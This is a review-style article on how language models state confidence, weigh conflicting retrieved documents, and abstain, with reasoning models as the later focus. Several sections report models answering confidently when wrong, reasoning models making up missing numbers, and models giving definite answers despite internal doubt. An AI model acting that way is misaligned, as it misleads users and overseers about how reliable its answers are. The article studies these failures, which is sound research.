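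Much of this improvement came from higher accuracy. When the model wrote out its working on the maths problems, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. A model that always states near-certainty would show roughly that drop in ECE just by getting more answers right. For Mistral 7B, the other model tested, ECE changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. The experiments are good evidence that reward models favour high stated confidence, but weaker evidence that RLHF is the main reason chat models state it, since supervised fine-tuning had already produced a model that did so.

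To fix this, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further, so that high confidence raised the score of good answers and lowered the score of bad ones. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting chat model had an ECE of 0.12, against 0.22 for the model trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward. AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so the confidence scores still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On the maths problems without working, the ECE was still 0.84.

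### What chat models wrote and how readers took it

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 MMLU questions to nine chat models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt didn't mention confidence, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Instructions to express confidence raised this to 65%. Across the prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

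Of the answers that expressed certainty, 53% were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. Guessing would have scored 25%. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but almost half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

The same study tested how readers respond to such phrases with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. An assistant called Marvin gave the beginning of an answer, and 25 players chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the phrase expressed certainty or was a plain statement such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. Since chat models wrote almost all their answers as plain statements unless told otherwise, most of their errors would have looked confident to these players.

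In a second version of the game, new players saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. For one group, Marvin always expressed certainty when right and doubt when wrong, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain. These players chose well in 76% of the early rounds and still only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was reliable again by then. Players who had instead seen five right answers that sounded doubtful recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. The groups were small, all the players lived in the United States, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

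### Asking for a number

If post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, it may be better to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* and, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express confidence. The two findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated than token probabilities.

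Stated confidence also tends to stay in a narrow band. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. The models mostly stated confidence above 90%, even though their accuracy differed considerably. Some 2026 models still behave this way. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their authors. One of them, DeepSeek V4, usually stated a confidence within about five points of 88%. When it saw the texts without any context, it was right 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this is, and other models in it stated much lower confidence.

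Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict Tian's. In the chat format, their six models' stated percentages had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71, and for every model this was worse than the ECE of its token probabilities. But they asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, so three of every four percentages were about a wrong answer. A user normally asks about the answer the model chose, which is right far more often. How stated percentages compare with token probabilities depends on details like this, much as Kim and Kang found when they changed only the prompt.

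### More confidence in an answer from its own turn

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed a model a question with one of the answer options, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured its confidence as the probability of "true", as a percentage, and in words from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

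All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 points for percentages and 27 points for words. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message. The difference also appeared on maths problems, TruthfulQA and questions without answer options. In the commercial model GPT-5.2, it was 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

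The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that when an answer appears in a model's own turn, the model treats that as a sign that it was confident in the answer. This would be partly reasonable in an ordinary conversation, because the answer a model chooses is right more often than the options it rejects. But in this experiment the researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones, so an answer's appearance there was no evidence that it was right.

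The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may account for part of the gap. For percentages, for example, one question was about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. It also matters for how models weigh sources, since a model that behaves this way will give a claim less weight when it comes from someone else, even if the evidence is the same.

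### Is the information lost or only hidden?

Researchers still disagree about how much post-training destroys. The formula for the trained model's probabilities allows for both possibilities. Suppose the reward only reinforces what the base model already favours, so that $R(x,y) = c \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ for some positive number $c$. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+c/\beta}$$

This is the base model with its probabilities made more extreme, and setting the temperature to $1+c/\beta$ would recover the original probabilities exactly. But if the reward also depends on factors unrelated to correctness, such as a style that raters like, no single temperature can recover them, because the reward changes some answers' probabilities more than others.

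Kadavath's early experiment, where adjusting a single temperature corrected most of the miscalibration, supports the first possibility. Measurements by Xie and colleagues on five post-trained open models also support it. Over seven tasks, the models' average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Their average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26. The probabilities had moved towards the extremes, staying near zero where accuracy was low and jumping to nearly one where accuracy passed a certain level.

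Temperature scaling worked less well in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). For a version of Llama 3.1 (8B) trained with DPO, the best temperature lowered ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, while further training designed to improve calibration lowered it to 0.024. This shows that the distortion wasn't uniform, but not necessarily that information was lost, since a more flexible correction than temperature might have worked. Training on calibration error alone reduced the model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

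Xie and colleagues found that more supervised fine-tuning could also repair calibration. For Qwen3 (4B), it lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. They had to choose the training examples carefully, because fine-tuning on the standard solutions to a set of maths problems reduced accuracy on such problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas using correct solutions written by the model itself raised it to 94.6%. A temperature change could not achieve this gain in AUROC on yes/no judgements, because it leaves their order unchanged. But the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included examples of the model judging its own answers, so the model may have learned something new about its errors instead of recovering what it had lost.

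A correction can also come from another model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used base models as a reference for correcting the confidence of post-trained ones, without needing the right answers. Using Gemma 3 (12B), a much smaller model from another company, as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the reference information came from Gemma, and GPT-4o may or may not have kept its own.

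A more direct test would compare the AUROC of a base model and its post-trained version, using the same questions and the same measure of confidence. ECE can't settle the question because it doesn't measure ranking. The models' stated confidence, at least, revealed little of the information. In tests by Leng and colleagues, its AUROC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7, even for the models they had trained to be better calibrated.

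## 2023 and 2024: first tests of which documents models believe

Most of the studies described so far tested what models answer from memory. By 2023, Microsoft's New Bing and ChatGPT's plugins were also giving chat models search results to read, and other tools were giving them text from users' files. In these systems, a retrieval program searches the web or a collection of files for passages that match the question, then adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers.

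All of this text arrives in the same context window, the stretch of text that a model can read at once. Only their wording distinguishes a drug regulator's guidance from a stranger's joke there, unless the developer labels them. With retrieval, a single bad web page could decide an answer, whereas before it could influence a model only as one of a vast number of pages in its training text.

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model a question without any document to find out what it remembers, then ask again with a document that contradicts that answer. A fair test also needs cases in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, because a model that ignored every document would never be misled by a false one.

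### One contrary document, or several that disagree

Early versions of the experiment swapped one name for another, producing sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Models mostly ignored these sentences and answered from memory. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the clumsy wording helped models notice the swap. They asked each of eight models a question and had it write a passage supporting its answer. Then they picked a different answer of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting that one. One passage stated that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website as proof.

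The questions concern facts about particular people, places and works. The researchers dropped a question if a passage did not support its answer, or if a model changed its answer after reading its own passage. For the remaining questions, the model chose between its remembered answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". The table shows how often it chose the remembered answer, excluding "Uncertain" replies.

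| Model | Two passages against memory | One for, two against | One for, one against | Two for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 50% | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3% | 35% | 58% | 84% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 3% | 22% | 58% | 73% |

When every passage contradicted a model's memorized answer, the model nearly always abandoned that answer. When some passages supported the memorized answer and others contradicted it, models gave it much more often, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues call a strong confirmation bias. The figures support this for GPT-4, but with one passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer slightly more often than its own.

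Some preference for memory is also reasonable under Bayes' rule. Two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so the model should fall back on its memory. But GPT-4 had answered only 51% of the original questions correctly without documents. Its preference for its own answer rose to about 80% on the most popular subjects. The researchers interpreted this as a stronger bias, but it would be sensible if the model's memory is more reliable on subjects that many people write about.

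The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Google's PaLM 2 chose its remembered answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came second. For the smaller Llama 2 model, the figures were 33% and 83%. GPT-4 hardly changed. The models also tended to follow the majority, as the table shows, although ChatGPT had written the additional contrary passages on request. These passages were more like the copied travel listings in the museum example than like independent sources, but the prompt did not include this information.

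### How wrong a document can be

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used false documents that varied in how far they were from the truth. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a real passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in steps of 20 years. They gave each name and place a slight, a significant and a comical change, turning "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface".

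One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered 20 mg from memory and changed its answer to the correct 30 mg after reading the true passage. It also adopted a false figure of 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer in the two kinds of conflict.

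| Model | Document false, memory right | Document right, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling which documents were wrong. Greater knowledge doesn't explain this, since both models answered about 46% of the questions correctly without documents.

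The larger the error in a document, the less often models adopted it, and the decline was steeper for the models that did best overall. The three models whose token probabilities the researchers could read also followed a contrary document less often when they were more confident in the answer they remembered. For every 10 percentage points of additional probability on that answer, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The effect is in the right direction but modest, since even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance of following the document by only 45 points.

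The probabilities were unreliable, which may have weakened the relationship. GPT-4o's remembered answers had an average token probability of 68%, but 47% of them were right. The probabilities still contained information that the model's answers did not use. Wu and colleagues took the answers GPT-4o gave with and without the document, ranked each one's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where either the memory or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%. It also made GPT-4o keep a wrong answer despite a correct document about four times as often as before, though this had been rare.

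Trusting an altered passage could be reasonable, so the 61% shouldn't be read as the rate at which GPT-4o misjudged its sources. The drug passages came from a medical reference work that clinicians use, and the researchers changed only the figure. GPT-4o's memory was right on 58% of the drug questions. If pages in such a work are right 95% of the time, and either the page or the memory must be right, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the page. A careful reader who didn't know about the tampering would also have accepted 45 mg. Rejecting 300 mg takes only a rough idea of how large doses usually are, so the results for large errors are a better measure of a model's judgement than the overall rate.

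The results also depended on the instructions. The standard prompt told the model to answer the question using the supplied text. When a looser prompt asked GPT-4 to apply "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew, it followed documents less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it did. Some of the apparent gullibility in these experiments therefore came from models following instructions.

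Adding four related passages reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%, and the model still adopted 87% of the correct ones. With the same addition, Claude Opus adopted slightly fewer false answers, but its use of correct ones fell from 90% to 78%.

### Relevance counted for more than credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used contested questions, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer", whereas the two studies above used questions with a settled answer. The researchers had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on subjects from pharmacology to folklore, searched Google for pages on each side, and extracted the passage from each page that best matched the question. They then showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is the share of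 these pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported, measured against at least five different opposing passages.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models. A passage's readability and the variety of its vocabulary had no relation to its win rate. In every model except GPT-4, passages that were closer in meaning to the question won more often. The GPT-4 comparison used only 38 passages, so it provides little evidence either way.

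A correlation of this kind could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the passages and measured the change in win rate. Some edits imitated what makes people trust a page by adding scientific references or an author's contact details, or by making the writing more objective, technical or confident. Other edits only made the passage fit the question better, for instance by adding keywords from it. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

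Compared with the control, the credibility edits made no difference or lowered the win rate, and the relevance edits raised it substantially. One of the successful edits only added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. That sentence adds no evidence, so a reader who weighs sources by their reliability should ignore it. Another successful edit added a sentence that made the passage's position obvious. Its success is weaker evidence that models weigh sources poorly, because the edit may simply have made the passage easier to interpret.

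Models were sometimes right to ignore the credibility edits. Claude Instant added the scientific references on request, without any studies to draw on, and the contact details were fake. Models were also right not to favour the more confident wording. The results show that models did not respond to the signs people use to judge credibility, but they don't establish that models couldn't recognise a reliable source. The passages came without web addresses, dates or page headings, so the models had no direct information about who had published them. The prompt also told them to use only the information in the text, which ruled out checking claims against memory.

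### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google gave all its US users AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing the summaries' mistakes. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that the feature recommended non-toxic glue for making cheese stick to pizza and told users that geologists advise eating one rock a day. Fortune (2024) quoted the suggested amount of glue, "about 1/8 cup", and traced the advice to what looked like a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

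Google's blog post *AI Overviews: About last week* says the system generally doesn't make things up because it shows only information that top web results support. In these cases, the supporting pages were the problem. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the summary linked to it. The glue advice also came from a page that matched the question. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," Chirag Shah, a professor who studies online search, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*. He added that the part of the system that writes the answer doesn't check whether relevant material is correct.

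Google called these isolated examples from very uncommon searches and pointed out that many of the screenshots were fake. The viral mistakes show that the same failure occurred in a real product using real pages, but not how often the feature was wrong.

Google responded by limiting satire, humour and user-generated content in the summaries and by switching the feature off for some searches. These changes keep bad pages away from the model but don't improve its judgement of the pages it still reads. 9to5Google later reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza again returned an amount, this time taken from news articles about the original blunder. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still listed the advice as persistent in mid-June. Choosing better sources would not have prevented this error, because the news articles were reliable and the system misread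 them. They mentioned the recipe as an example of a mistake.

### Unable to judge sources, or able but not doing it?

These results, from models of 2023 and early 2024, left two explanations open. The models may have been unable to tell a good source from a bad one. The programmer Simon Willison took roughly this view of the glue episode in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* (Willison, 2024), calling gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs". Alternatively, the models may have learned from their training text which kinds of source tend to be reliable, but not applied this knowledge when a passage answered the question and the prompt told them to use the passage.

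The effect of the looser prompt in ClashEval favours the second explanation, as does the accuracy that Wu and colleagues gained by using token probabilities. But both results concern how much the model relies on its own memory. Checking a document against memory is only one way to catch a false one, and it doesn't help when that memory contains nothing relevant to the question.

Wan and colleagues came closer to a direct test by asking models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five. The ratings had little to do with which passages the models relied on in their answers. The study didn't compare the ratings with the actual reliability of the pages, so it's unclear whether the models judged credibility well but didn't use those judgments, or judged it poorly and so may have had no sound judgments to use.

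To settle whether the source itself affects a model's answer, a test would need to keep the claim fixed and change only the named source. It would also need to ask the model separately which source is more credible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran one of the later controlled experiments of this kind, *Whose Facts Win?*, and wrote that no earlier study had examined the role of the source when documents conflict.

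## Late 2024 and 2025: reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Such models write out long reasoning before giving a final answer. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, where a program can check final answers and reward correct ones.

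Reasoning at length before answering could improve a model's judgement of its own answers. The model can recall related facts, try a second method and compare the results. If the two methods disagree, the answer is less likely to be right, and the disagreement is in the text the model processes before it states its confidence.

The same training could also teach models to guess, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Long reasoning may also make a model too confident in its first idea. If most of the reasoning defends that idea, the model has read mostly arguments for it by the time it states its confidence.

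### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions for testing whether models "know what they know". Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The researchers kept a question only if a second person, answering independently, gave the same answer. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

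A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, and so does a response that names the right footballer but adds that another player may have scored too. The last column gives Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate (incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct), calculated from the other columns.

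| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |

GPT-4o almost never abstained, although it was wrong more often than right. The two reasoning models abstained more than OpenAI's chat models. The clearest comparison is between o1-mini and GPT-4o mini, both of which answered few questions correctly. o1-mini gave 27 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only half a point fewer right ones. Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference, because OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the post-training. Anthropic's chat models abstained more than either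 reasoning model.

Wei and colleagues also asked the four OpenAI models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and plotted it against accuracy. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but all four models were consistently overconfident. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated than the smaller one. Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four older OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. This lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence.

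For a second plot, the researchers asked each question 100 times and measured confidence by how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched accuracy, so it was a better indication of the model's reliability than the percentages the model wrote.

### More answers and more errors in o3

The next generation of reasoning models abstained less. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini with a system card, a report on a model's safety tests. The card (OpenAI, 2025) gives results for PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" appears to be the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, since o3's hallucination rate and accuracy on SimpleQA add up to exactly 100%. If so, the two columns on the right follow from the published figures.

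| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, incorrect | Neither | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis's definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Consistent with this, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1, adding 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. For o4-mini, OpenAI noted that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The difference between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 47% to 49% and wrong answers from 44% to 51%. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

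Both o1 and the models compared with it are reasoning models, so these results don't show that reasoning makes models guess, although they attracted headlines about reasoning models hallucinating more. Willison (2025) also noted that OpenAI had, as far as he could tell, published no further details of PersonQA, so outsiders couldn't check the questions.

### Questions that have no answer

A better test compares a reasoning model with the chat model it came from. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, did this with 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog if the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers created some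 of the maths questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

A response counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for the missing information or pointed out the problem. Another language model classified the responses, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

One matched pair was Llama 3.3 (70B) and a version trained to reason using DeepSeek R1's output; the other was Qwen 2.5 (32B) and its reasoning version, s1.1. Abstaining fell by 24% on average after the reasoning training. It fell even on maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on, even though s1.1 got more of the answerable questions right than Qwen. When a problem left out a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to solve the problem.

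Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but it abstained just as often on one set of maths questions and less often on another. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, with mixed results. o1's average score for abstaining was close to those of the other leading models, and it did better than GPT-4o on some questions with false premises.

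Tülu 3's developer published a version of the models from each training stage, which helps to identify the stage that reduces abstention. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made the models abstain more, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, made them abstain less.

### Changing only the reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 maths competition problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions fell by 80% or more in some cases. The trained Llama 3.1 (8B) declined none of 600 unanswerable maths word problems.

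They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the same Llama model declined 79% of the word problems. It also declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after the standard training. The smallest of the four models barely improved on maths. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell slightly, but one Qwen model dropped from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

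This is strong evidence that the reward makes models abstain less and that the effect is easy to reverse in most models. But the remedy taught them to recognise defective questions, which is a narrower skill than admitting doubt. The reward still encouraged them to guess on hard questions, because "I don't know" earned nothing when a problem had an answer, even if the model had little chance of finding it. The tests also included no answerable factual questions, so they can't show whether the models had become too ready to decline those.

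### Better stated confidence

Other studies from the same period found that reasoning models are better at judging their own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families. Both kinds of model had to reason step by step, assess their confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration.

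The results below are for one set of factual questions, on which reasoning did not help the models find the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (chat) | 52% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 64% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (chat) | 51% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 45% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

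All three reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts here, so getting more answers right can't explain the gain in calibration. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On another set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of about 85% or 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range but went below 55% too rarely.

To find out where the gain came from, Yoon and colleagues asked the models for an answer and a confidence level at eleven points, from before the reasoning began to its end. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily along the way, while the chat models' calibration stayed flat or got worse. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when its reasoning mentioned that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came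 up as an alternative, and rose again when the reasoning ruled out Pericles.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's written reasoning and asked the model again for its confidence. When they removed the passages where the model considered alternatives or changed course, its ECE on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised it to just 0.063, so the benefit came mainly from thinking about the question. Chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on the same questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

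Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on improved the models' uncertainty estimates. On average across all the models studied, reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others but only modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' estimates were less reliable in knowledge-based subjects, such as law and history, than in maths.

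### Guessing how long people live

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven commercial and open models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easy science questions.

Different question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty alone. Suppose a model is told that a man has reached the age of 80. It guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 20 years of the truth. This is almost certain for any sensible guess. If the model knows only that the person is male and must be right to within one year, even the best guess will probably be wrong. Official US life tables give the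 true probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $k$ is the guess, $r$ is the permitted error in years, $S_i$ is the chance that a person of this sex and current age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The researchers could therefore compare the model's confidence with a known probability for each question, without averaging over many right and wrong answers.

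When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident on tests where it scores below 80% and underconfident on tests where it scores above. This is another reason not to compare model generations across tests of different difficulty.

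The reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty much more closely than the chat models' did. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. One chat model, Claude 3 Haiku, hardly changed its confidence with difficulty.

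But the reasoning models were also newer. All five dated from 2025, while five of the six chat models dated from 2024, and some of those were small. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a hard-easy effect about as weak as that of the reasoning models, possibly because it was newer or because it can also reason before answering, but its ECE was higher, at 0.098. Comparing DeepSeek's models is more informative, because the company built R1 on the same base model as its chat model V3. R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124. Together with the matched pairs in Yoon's study, this makes it likely that reasoning training accounts for part of the difference. The study of these 11 models can't show how large that part is, and it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

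### More working does not always help

Yoon and colleagues found no consistent further improvement in calibration when they made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" at the end of the working. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models became more overconfident at higher reasoning settings, especially on questions they got wrong. The four models they tested often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The study included no chat models, so it is compatible with Yoon's results. Reasoning models can be overconfident and still be less so than chat models.

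*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash scientific statements and asked it to predict how confident experts were in them. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. This tested how the model judges other people's claims, and reasoning may affect that differently from how it judges its own answers. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reported that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence on problems with several solutions. However, models tend to write more on harder problems, so difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

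How a model uses the extra reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Mei and colleagues asked models to look for flaws in reasoning the models had already produced. This improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Rating an answer and declining to give one

Yoon's study and AbstentionBench both tested reasoning models built from Qwen 2.5 (32B). The one in Yoon's study gave better confidence estimates than the original, while the one in AbstentionBench abstained less. These results don't conflict, because the studies tested different skills. In Yoon's study, the model had to give an answer and then estimate how likely it was to be right. In AbstentionBench, the model wasn't asked for its confidence and had to decide for itself whether to withhold a definite answer.

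A model can state its confidence accurately and still fail to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model's stated confidence always matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 10% confidence are right 10% of the time. If it also answers every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. Rewarding correct final answers encourages this behaviour, since any answer with a chance of being right is better than none, and the model has no reason to lose track of how likely it is to be right. The tests of stated confidence don't detect this problem. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 responses in which models had hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

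There is some direct evidence that models answer despite having doubts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their working than in their final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) describing when to abstain made both chat and reasoning models abstain more, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

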